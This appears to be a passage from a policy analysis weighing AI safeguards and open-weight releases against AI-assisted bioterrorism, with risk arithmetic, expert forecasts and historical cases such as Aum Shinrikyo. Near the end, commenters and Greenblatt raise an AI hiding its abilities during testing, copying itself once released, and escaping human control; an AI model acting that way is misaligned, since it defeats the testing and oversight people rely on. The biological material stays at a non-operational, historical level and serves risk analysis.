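In March 2025, a month before Toner's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed much tighter control. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Most of their paper is about rivalry between states, which they think threats of sabotage can restrain. Because terrorists are less predictable, the three argue that governments should limit what terrorists can do and not rely on changing what they want.

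They would do this by controlling chips, weights and the behaviour of models:

- Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence for each sale and would record where every chip went. Inspectors would check the records, and chips could report their own location and shut down if someone moved them without permission.
- Companies would guard their weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. Governments would agree never to allow the release of weights for a model as capable as an expert virologist.
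- Developers would use refusals, filters and identity checks. Governments would test these safeguards and make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to make model weights safe from the most capable states. They think doing so could take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They consider public release of the weights a greater danger than theft by a rival power, because it would give terrorists permanent access.

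Their two main reasons for strict control are that the harm is irreversible and that biology favours the attacker. Developing a cure takes longer than creating a threat, and a pathogen multiplies by itself in the meantime. They would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could be catastrophic. They compare the problem with missile defence, on which the United States spent heavily during the Cold War without making nuclear weapons obsolete.

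Esvelt agrees that cures would come too late but is much more hopeful about defence. Respirators and germicidal lights work without anyone knowing which virus is in the air, so people can put them in place years before an attack. If such equipment can contain an outbreak, attackers need not have the advantage in biology forever. Otherwise, a delay only postpones the danger, and lasting restriction looks more attractive despite its drawbacks.

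Toner has no objection in principle to controls on chips, weights or behaviour, but does not think they can hold back a fixed capability for long. Suppose nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and catch fewer of the guilty. Toner expects the same of AI controls. Export rules may limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips a leading model needs, but they will not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

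The nuclear precedent that both Esvelt and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on is weaker for AI, because enriched uranium has stayed difficult to make while the cost of a given AI capability keeps falling. The precedent is still a good argument that rivals can cooperate and that controls need not ruin an industry. Esvelt credits international cooperation with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists, and points out that the controls did not prevent the peaceful use of nuclear power, which avoided 74 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1971 and 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, because neither country wanted it to reach terrorists.

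Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus on chips with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This correlation explains why the best models need enormous clusters, but it does not address Toner's argument, which is about a fixed level of performance.

Their paper, published before Toner's essay, suggests a better reply. They never claim that any single control is reliable. Location checks on chips, for example, are meant to reduce the number that smugglers can use. Several imperfect barriers together may stop many attackers whom a single barrier would not. This fairly answers the charge that controls will be ineffective, if the goal is to reduce the number of attacks. But it doesn't address the intrusion, which would still grow each year as the rules covered more people and machines.

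The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. If governments should withhold a technology because it favours attackers, that reason disappears once defenders have the advantage, which is also when Esvelt would end restrictions. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. But she finds that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something more modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two and giving defenders time to adapt, which she also supports.

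### Acting without a warning

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives a different reason for acting early. It tries to prevent rare catastrophes because they come with little warning and a developer cannot deal with them by trial and error. It makes this point about new kinds of weapon in particular, but it also mentions the lack of warning when discussing known weapons, and treats it as a general reason to favour prevention.

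Developers can learn to prevent most misuse by trial and error, because each failure is small. When criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails, for example, the developer notices and makes the next version better at stopping them. Anthropic thinks chemical weapons may be partly like this, because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities could detect some of them. But a pandemic could begin with a single release, so developers might have no clear evidence that their safeguards were too weak until it was already under way.

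Patient attackers make it harder to tell from the absence of attacks whether models are helping anyone prepare one. If an attack takes four years from a model's first useful answer to the release of the biological agent, four years without an attack don't show whether models gave such help in that time. A sceptic who wants to wait for evidence would have to look elsewhere, such as to laboratory trials or intelligence work.

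A long period without an attack can also hide a failed safeguard. Constantin reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Even if one of them had obtained dangerous help, the harm might not have happened by the time Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a later risk report. A company that relies on prevention has to test its safeguards constantly, because it cannot count on seeing the consequences when they fail.

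Anthropic expects that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months, so a filter could spoil the project without catching every question. The attacker can keep trying, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Anthropic concedes that it may be wrong about the number of exchanges, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and need no further help.

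Lack of warning cannot by itself settle how strict safeguards should be. One could cite it to support almost any precaution against any imagined disaster, so there must be other reasons to think the danger plausible, and the precaution's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. In February Anthropic judged that its models added very little to the risk from known weapons. It considered it highly unlikely overall that someone would try to create a new one, succeed and then release it. It had not extended its filters to every use that might help such a project, because it feared this would harm medical research, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the drawbacks. Four months later it accepted many of those drawbacks when it released Fable 5 with far broader filters.

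Anthropic also finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted biological attacks. If it is right, time gained now is worth less than Esvelt and Toner hope, and there is more reason to adopt the lasting restrictions that Hendrycks and colleagues favour, which no single company can provide.

### If every attacker were fully patient

If no attacker ever gives up, dies or turns to another method, delay does not reduce the number of attackers. Its value then depends on what they face when the wait ends.

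Lasting restrictions work poorly against a fully patient attacker, who can wait for a single theft, careless developer or open release anywhere in the world. If the chance of such a lapse were 5% a year, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be about 64%. Layers of imperfect control are useful against attackers who might be caught or discouraged, but they only delay one who never stops looking for a gap.

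Delaying an attacker who will wait as long as necessary can still be worthwhile if people use the time to build defences. Under Esvelt's plan, hospitals would use it to buy respirators and governments to set up detection. If they finish before the restrictions fail, the attacker gains little by waiting. Toner's version is less secure because the buffer may end before the defences are ready. Even so, the attacker would face whatever people had built by then, and respirators for hospital staff alone could save many lives.

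This conclusion depends on defences that keep working as attackers improve. An attacker who waits until 2035 will have the AI models available then. Toner accepts that defenders can often use better models than attackers, but thinks this will help only somewhat, and only in some cases. Respirators and clean air have an advantage because they protect against many different pathogens, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

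An attacker's full patience therefore strengthens the case for building defences more than the case for safeguards. AI companies can provide some of the delay, but governments, hospitals and manufacturers would have to build most of the defences.

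## How to weigh a harm that arrives years later

Most real attackers would probably neither give up at the first refusal nor wait forever. The value of delaying them depends on how dangerous each year is, how many attackers remain when the delay ends, and what defences they then face.

The danger of a single year is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a given harm occurs. Call it h₀ without safeguards and h₁ with them, and let D be the number of deaths if the harm occurs. Safeguards that hold for T years then save, on average,

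T × (h₀ − h₁) × D.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus in the laboratory. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Two years at the lower rate would cut the chance of an epidemic by about 1.7 percentage points. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would save 1,700 lives on average. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses an average of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, which would raise the number of lives saved to 42,500.

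Part of this saving comes from DNA screening rather than safeguards on models. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and safeguards on AI models do little to prevent accidents.

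The formula also depends on two conditions. One is that the delay does not change when the dangerous period ends. Suppose good defences will be ready in 2036, and unprotected models would arrive in 2027 without safeguards and in 2029 with them. The delay then shortens the dangerous period from nine years to seven. But if governments relax because of the delay and finish the defences in 2038, the period still lasts nine years.

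The other condition is that attackers who are blocked during the delay do not attack afterwards. If they all wait, unusually many attacks will occur once an unprotected model appears, and the formula counts deaths as prevented when they have only moved to a later year. If the dangerous period never ends and every attacker waits, safeguards can only postpone the harm.

### How many attackers are still waiting

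Attrition is the loss of waiting attackers through arrest, death, quarrels, loss of interest or a change of method. Suppose that a new attackers appear each year and that each one leaves at a rate of r per year. If N attackers are waiting, their number changes by a − rN a year. Starting from none, the number still waiting after T years is

N = a(1 − e^(−rT)) / r,

where e is about 2.718. As an illustration, let one attacker appear each year (a = 1), with r = 0.5 and a delay of two years. Two attackers will have appeared, and on average about 1.26 will remain. If defences meanwhile halve each attacker's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks falls by about 68%. With r = 0 nobody leaves, so only the defences help and the fall is 50%.

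The table repeats the calculation for other invented values.

| Attrition rate (r) | Length of delay | Attackers who appear | Still waiting at the end | Fall in successes if defences also halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.81 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2 | 1.26 | 68% |
| 0 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10 | 6.32 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 10 | 1.99 | 90% |

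A short delay achieves little through attrition unless attackers leave quickly. Over a long delay, even slow attrition adds up, because the number waiting can never exceed a/r, the rate at which attackers arrive divided by the rate at which they leave. Attackers also drop out while they prepare, but they would do that without the delay too, so it doesn't change the percentages.

Assuming that all attackers give up at the same rate overstates the benefit of long delays. Suppose that half of all attackers give up at a rate of 1 per year and the other half never do. The average rate is still 0.5, but after ten years 5.5 of the ten attackers remain, rather than two, and nearly all of them are persistent. If persistent attackers are also more skilled, the danger falls by even less than the number of attackers does. Historical evidence of how quickly attackers gave up matters more here than refining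 the algebra.

Some attackers who abandon biology switch to another weapon, such as a gun, and may still kill people. The benefit is then only the difference in harm between the two attacks, which is large if the biological attack would have caused a pandemic.

The number of new attackers each year can also change. Righetti points out that a person is less likely to attempt a project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success than one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. An unprotected model could therefore attract people who would never have started, and safeguards could deter some people before they begin to wait. Righetti also warns that terrorism comes in waves and that one well-publicised attack could inspire copycats. If a wave began just as a delay ended, there would be far more attackers than the formula predicts.

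### Why the first attack comes too late as a warning

Waiting for an attack to show that safeguards are necessary may give other attackers time to get the help they want. Suppose an attack takes two years to prepare after a model gives its first useful answers, and models help one capable attacker a year. When the first attack happens, the people who received help during the previous two years are still preparing. Safeguards adopted then would not stop them, because they already have the answers.

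With no attrition, two attackers are in this pipeline. At the attrition rate of 0.5 used above, there are about 1.26. If developers and legislators take another year to respond, a further year's worth of attackers gets help. The police might catch some of them, since everyone would be looking for them after the first attack, but the new safeguards would not have helped catch them.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the best case for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He observes that the public resents the burden of preparing for a disaster but accepts drastic measures after a smaller one, which he calls a "foreshock". He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the foreshock would be too late. Alexander thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions, but not of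 misuse of open-weight models. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that someone will first kill two people with AI's help, and governments will then panic and ban everything.

Alexander also gives the main counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may try one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Preparation time makes this more likely, because the first attack reflects the models available when the attacker got help, perhaps two years earlier. The warning is useful only if the time between mildly helpful and extremely helpful models is longer than the preparation and response combined, which take three years in the example above. Only about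 fifteen months separated Anthropic's May 2025 warning about novices from its statement that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some tasks. This pace suggests that models could improve a great deal in three years, although the change over those fifteen months was not a thousandfold increase in danger.

Two points favour Alexander. A small attack probably takes less preparation than a pandemic, so it may well come first. Alexander also expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments before biology does, and hacking has almost no pipeline, because victims often notice an attack within days. A ban on powerful open-weight models after a hacking disaster would also protect against biological misuse. But a government reacting to hacking might restrict only hacking abilities, and no ban would remove copies people had already downloaded.

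OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Futurism that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards for its own models.

### A rule from cryptography

Cryptographers' rule is to start early against an adversary who stores material and waits. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them years later with a quantum computer, which could solve some of the mathematical problems that current encryption depends on. Organisations therefore have to change their encryption well before such a computer exists. Mosca (2015) warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems that must keep secrets for a long time should change even sooner.

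Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, expresses this as an inequality. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the time needed to move to new encryption, and Z the time until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is reason to worry if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years, needs five years to change its systems, and expects a quantum computer that could break its current encryption to arrive in twelve years. A record sent just before the change is complete must stay secret until year fifteen, three years after the computer is expected, so the hospital is already late in starting the change.

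The same reasoning applies to an attacker who stores help from an AI model, either as answers or as downloaded weights. X becomes how long that help stays useful, Y how long it takes to put safeguards in place, and Z how long it takes the attacker to get everything else the attack needs, such as a laboratory or a skilled partner. If X + Y is greater than Z, some of the help given before the safeguards will still be useful when the attacker is ready.

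Mosca adds that rushing the change is expensive and disruptive and leaves weaknesses in the new systems. Similarly, Anthropic broadened its biology filters in June 2026 and had to loosen them two months later.

The comparison fails in other ways. An eavesdropper who has recorded a message only has to decrypt it, but an attacker with a model's answers still has to do the laboratory work, and may fail. Recorded messages also cost little to keep, while an attacker who waits may be arrested or give up.

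Answers that an attacker stores now can also become redundant. An attacker who gets no answer in 2026 may get a better one from an unprotected model in 2028, whereas an eavesdropper who fails to record a message cannot obtain it later. Early safeguards therefore matter most if later models are protected too, or if the attacker would spend the intervening years working on the answers. A hospital that changes its encryption also protects its new records whatever other hospitals do, but one developer's safeguards do not stop attackers from using another developer's model.

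### Releases that nobody can recall

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The developer of a closed model can still change it. One commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* recalls that users found xAI's Grok 3 willing to help with chemical weapons and assassinations. xAI then changed the model's behaviour, which it could not have done for copies on other people's computers.

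Economists have studied such one-way decisions since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefit of a project and generally justifies some restriction. The standard example is a wild area that someone can develop now or later but cannot restore. If its value will become clearer with time, keeping the choice open has a benefit, which economists call option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics, where "option value" has another meaning.

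Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the idea in a simple form. Applied to an AI model, let R be the later payoff from releasing the weights and K the later payoff from keeping them closed, both uncertain today. Writing E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the option value is

E[max(R, K)] − max(E[R], E[K]).

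The first term is the outcome a developer can expect if it learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the outcome it can expect if it has to choose today. The difference is never negative, because a developer that learns the facts can always ignore them and make the choice it would have made today.

Suppose releasing a model brings benefits worth 10, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes harm worth 60. Keeping it closed is worth 0. Release then has an average value of 10 − 6 = 4, so a developer that must decide today should release. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then release it only if it is safe, which has an average value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value of waiting is 9 − 4 = 5, so waiting is better as long as the value lost from a year without the open model is less than 5.

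The gain from delay comes entirely from learning. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A developer that holds back its weights for a year without running any tests loses a year and learns nothing, although defences may have improved in the meantime.

Some facts about a model may emerge only after its release. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not a development project went ahead. Laboratory trials of a closed model fit that assumption, because a developer can run them without releasing the model. But trials cannot show how many people would misuse an open model, or how much good independent researchers would do with it. A developer can learn part of this by first giving a few outsiders access that it can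 still withdraw.

Both imposing safeguards and waiting may cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter discusses postponing action on global warming until the science improves, which would avoid spending money that cannot be recovered but would let warming continue, perhaps irreversibly. In biology, if a patient dies because a filter slowed a drug's development, that loss is as permanent as a death in an attack. But the filter is easier to undo than an answer a model has already given. Option value therefore favours strict safeguards at first, provided someone is gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing them.

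How much option value favours safeguards is less clear. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For an AI model, too, whether a release would cause a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand probably matters more than option value.

### Why discounting changes little

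Economists usually give a future benefit less weight than a present one. Fisher, for example, divides next year's payoff by one plus the discount rate. By this reasoning, a distant attack might seem to count for much less than the inconvenience of a filter today.

Discounting makes little difference over a few years. At an illustrative rate of 3% a year, a harm two years away keeps 94% of its weight and a harm five years away keeps 86%. Over fifty years, the same rate would leave only 23%, which is why discounting matters so much in climate policy. Forecasts of biological risk differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so a 14% reduction can hardly decide whether safeguards are worthwhile.

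Discounting gives delay alone a small value. If all attackers wait and no defences improve, delaying an attack by two years reduces the present value of the harm by about 6% at the same 3% rate. The people who would have died also live two years longer.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that there would be around 100,000 more expected deaths a year if anyone could download models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The comparison is with a situation where nobody can download such models and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the difference comes from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* puts that increase at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

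A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, well beyond "somewhat more". The rest probably comes from two factors that Greenblatt mentions but doesn't quantify. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme events account for much of the average. An early attack might also get enough attention to inspire others, as mass shootings seem to do in the United States.

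An invented breakdown shows how the total could arise. A 0.15% chance of 30 million deaths gives 45,000 expected deaths, and a further 0.01% chance of 300 million gives 30,000. If copycats add a third to that sum, the total is 100,000. More than half of it comes from copycats and disasters ten times worse than COVID-19, the parts with the least evidence. One commenter thought the 0.1% was too low and asked where it came from. Greenblatt told another reader that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but were not yet public.

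Later published estimates are mostly lower. Righetti estimates that if AI taught laboratory skills and helped plan attacks, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median increase of about 6,000. If AI also helped discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate of total expected deaths would reach 50,000. The range around the 14,000 estimate runs from about 1,200 to 305,000, and Greenblatt's figure lies well within it.

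Part of the gap may come from the type of average used. Righetti's 14,000 appears to be the median of many simulations, which a few catastrophic runs barely affect. Multiplying the 1.05% chance by a mean of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000. That mean depends on very rare events. Righetti finds means of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million deaths across several sources, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

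The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a higher probability, estimating that the yearly risk of a large epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An increase of 1.2 percentage points would produce 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic killed about 8 million people. But the institute found that an OpenAI model had already matched such a team by April 2025. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median risk of only 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after learning that models had not helped novices in a laboratory trial. The two surveys had different respondents, but the comparison suggests that experts overestimated how much a good test score would raise the risk.

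Vasco Grilo, commenting on another copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, compared Greenblatt's estimate with deaths from past epidemics. Since 1900, epidemics have killed an average share of humanity each year that would equal about 2.4 million people today. Greenblatt's estimate would add roughly 4% to that. Grilo did not know whether this increase was too high or too low.

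Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is annual, so a rule that delayed such open releases by two years would save 200,000 lives if no attacker waited. If every attacker waited and defences stayed the same, the rule would only postpone those deaths. At the illustrative attrition rate of 0.5, it would save about 74,000 lives, or about 137,000 if defences also halved an attack's chance of success. If the true annual death toll is a tenth of Greenblatt's figure, those last two numbers fall to about 7,400 and 13,700.

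### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against such releases

Greenblatt values the expected deaths at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are as large. On those grounds alone, releasing the models would be a mistake. But Greenblatt is more worried that very capable AI systems will later escape human control, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and modify advanced models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably reduce the takeover risk enough to outweigh the deaths.

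Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if it lowered that figure by about one part in 16,000. The argument looks strong because such a small reduction would be enough, but it is fragile for the same reason. If open weights raised the risk of a takeover by the same fraction, for example by helping more developers build powerful systems, the release would be twice as bad as the biological deaths alone. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights raise or lower the risk.

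Greenblatt does not recommend the releases either, because they would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. Greenblatt advises people who mainly fear losing control of AI not to start a draining political fight with the popular open-weight movement over releases that probably help their cause. They should instead hold companies to their published safety policies and press for less demanding precautions. Greenblatt guesses that removing dangerous virology data from an open model's training might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

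One commenter saw little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models, since most worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models with the virology removed and keep the large ones closed, with little loss to safety research. One reply predicted that researchers would move to somewhat larger models, but another conceded a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter to their work. The objection weakens Greenblatt's case, which relies mainly on the benefit to safety research.

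Other commenters thought open weights could make the later danger worse. A country such as North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model, might be able to adapt one for weapons work. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during testing and then spread on its own once its weights were public. Another commenter feared that a wave of biological attacks would leave societies less able to make good decisions about AI, as COVID-19 seemed to do. Any of these effects could cancel a benefit of one part in 16,000.

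Some people also doubted the number of deaths. One commenter argued that terrorists who wanted to kill as many people as possible already had easier ways to do so and did not use them. Transformer adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential attackers greatly lowers the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts were enough to support probabilities this low.

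Someone else argued for condemning the releases early, so that the critics would have credibility after a disaster. Greenblatt leaves some room for this by not counting a stated opinion as campaigning. Alexander similarly suggests making an honest prediction but saving political effort for other causes. However, stating an opinion or making a prediction does not get released weights back.

Greenblatt's argument applies only below a certain level of capability. Greenblatt writes that open release would probably become harmful on balance once models could make AI research about one and a half times faster or could survive and copy themselves without human help. It would also become much more dangerous once models could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Anthropic's description of Fable 5 suggests that closed models are at least approaching that last capability.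 If open-weight models follow within months, Greenblatt's reasons for tolerating their release may soon no longer apply.

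## How patient attackers have been

The attrition rates in the previous calculations were invented, because nobody has measured how quickly people give up on a biological attack. Few groups have ever made a sustained attempt, and those that failed quietly may have left no record. The public cases still offer a test of the premise that the most dangerous attackers are also the most patient. Some of these attackers kept returning to a project after it failed, which shows persistence but not necessarily the patience to get it right.

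### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. Japanese investigators concentrated on its chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned its members in detail about the biological work. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) filled much of that gap with help from key insiders, some of them on death row. The chronology below follows Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on the same research.

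- Early 1990: The cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to obtain a toxin. They released what they had made near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody fell ill.
- Autumn 1990: Police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.
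- 1992: Asahara restarted the biological programme, apparently on a whim, and switched to anthrax.
- 1993: The anthrax releases harmed no one. The cult returned to the toxin on a smaller scale and failed again.
- 1994 and 1995: The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and then in the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Police then arrested Asahara and other key members.

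The Council on Foreign Relations profile *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a newspaper investigation that counted at least nine failed biological attacks by the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led interviews about the cult, said of its persistence, "It's striking that they kept coming back to this" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum had ample money and people. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, although only about a dozen took part directly in the attacks and other crimes. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent some $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on all its weapons of mass destruction. That is between the estimates for South Africa's and Iraq's biological programmes alone, which are $30 million and $80 million.

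Another five years would have helped Aum's biological programme only if someone had used them to find out what was going wrong. The head of the programme had trained in virology, but the cult was working with bacteria, which require different practical skills. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult was persistent, but it rushed. It released its toxin in 1990 even though tests on mice had shown no effect, and three years later it began producing anthrax in bulk without evidence that its material was dangerous.

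Aum had worked on chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and it relied on the chemical ones after its biological attacks failed. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their effort. Even the most persistent non-state biological attacker on record therefore switched to a weapon that killed 20 people but could not have started a pandemic.

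CNAS describes the police pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", yet occasional police actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times, without the police knowing it. A project that takes years is exposed to many such interruptions, including some unrelated to the weapon.

Bleek warns that Aum failed as much because it bungled the task as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept. The cult needed somebody who could recognise its mistakes and would admit them. A capable AI model might provide part of this, so Aum's failure is less reassuring now than it was in 2012.

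### The Rajneeshees and Biopreparat

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, set up a commune in rural Oregon in 1981. In 1984 some of its leaders planned to win control of the county government in the November election by making other voters too ill to vote. As a trial, they contaminated food at local restaurants with a common cause of food poisoning. The attack made 751 people ill and killed none.

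The plot was small and its aim modest. The commune had thousands of residents and its own medical staff, including a nurse who helped lead the plot, and the agent required little specialised skill. The election gave the plotters a deadline, and they had no reason to continue after it. They were also trying other methods, such as bringing in thousands of homeless people as new voters. The following year, members of the same circle plotted to shoot a federal prosecutor. Investigators did not learn that the poisoning was deliberate until 1985, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides.

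A safeguard that delayed this group by a few months would probably have prevented the poisoning, because an attack after the election would have served no purpose. But the group hardly needed an AI model, and its attack was nothing like a pandemic. Its patience is evidence about people with a local grievance, but we can learn little from it about people who want to kill on a vast scale.

The Soviet Union was patient in developing biological weapons. It created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned these weapons, and the network continued offensive work until the early 1990s. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. Righetti cites an estimate that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons, compared with $700 million for the earlier American programme. The Soviet Union built up stocks and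 production plants but never used the weapons in a war. In 1979, an accident at a military facility released anthrax and killed dozens of people nearby.

The Soviet programme had time, money and staff. Its weak point was secrecy. Senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992 and told Western governments what it was doing. The Soviet state could develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, so it didn't have to choose between them. The programme ran for almost two decades, so withholding a technology for two or three years would have made little difference to it.

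The three cases don't support a general rule that more dangerous attackers are more patient. Biopreparat was the most capable and the most patient, but it belonged to a state that held its weapons in reserve. Aum had the strongest wish to kill indiscriminately and was too impatient to find out whether its weapons worked. The Rajneeshees succeeded quickly because they attempted something easy.

### How long terrorists plan

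Studies of ordinary terrorism cover more cases, though mostly attacks with guns and explosives. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots against Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, and used court papers and news reports to estimate when 30 of them began. The average plot lasted about 270 days, and 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days. Kaplan's fitted curve implies that about a quarter lasted more than a year and about 3% more than two years.

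The National Institute of Justice's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008) describes a study of 60 cases in the United States over 25 years and a follow-up that looked more closely at international and environmental groups. International groups took an average of 92 days to plan an attack, and environmental groups took 14. But Islamic extremists spent several years planning to destroy New York landmarks in the 1990s, and about 11% of the international groups' known preparations took place more than a year before the attack.

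Righetti reports that another study, by Smith and colleagues, found that lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. This is better evidence that loners are hard to catch than that they plan for five years, because a count that ends with arrest can include years after a first attack. Righetti also warns that it is unclear how much these people were doing during that time.

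These numbers are an uncertain guide to patience. Of Kaplan's 35 plots, 28 ended in arrest, so many of the plotters might have continued for longer. Kaplan also left out plots that people abandoned, which would show how quickly they lose interest. Planning time also depends on the weapon. Someone who builds a bomb in four months might have kept working for longer if the bomb had required it. Still, most of these people chose methods that they could complete within a year, which is some evidence that long projects do not appeal to them.

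Righetti tries to estimate perseverance directly, as the share of people who would continue for longer after putting at least a month's work into a biological attack. The table compares his estimate with two of its sources. One is a set of past terrorist and biological plots, whose length a researcher judged from public reports. The other is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and skilled forecasters.

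| Still working after | Past plots | Survey medians | Righetti's estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46–58% | about 35% | 32% (20–60%) |
| 6 months | 37–64% | about 15% | 16% (7–40%) |
| 12 months | 5–45% | about 5% | 8% (2–30%) |
| 24 months | 5–25% | about 1% | 4% (1–20%) |

Righetti estimates that the number of people still working halves each time the duration doubles. Half of those who have worked for a month give up within another month, but it takes another year for half of those who have worked for a year to give up. This supports the earlier warning that assuming a constant attrition rate overstates the benefit of long delays.

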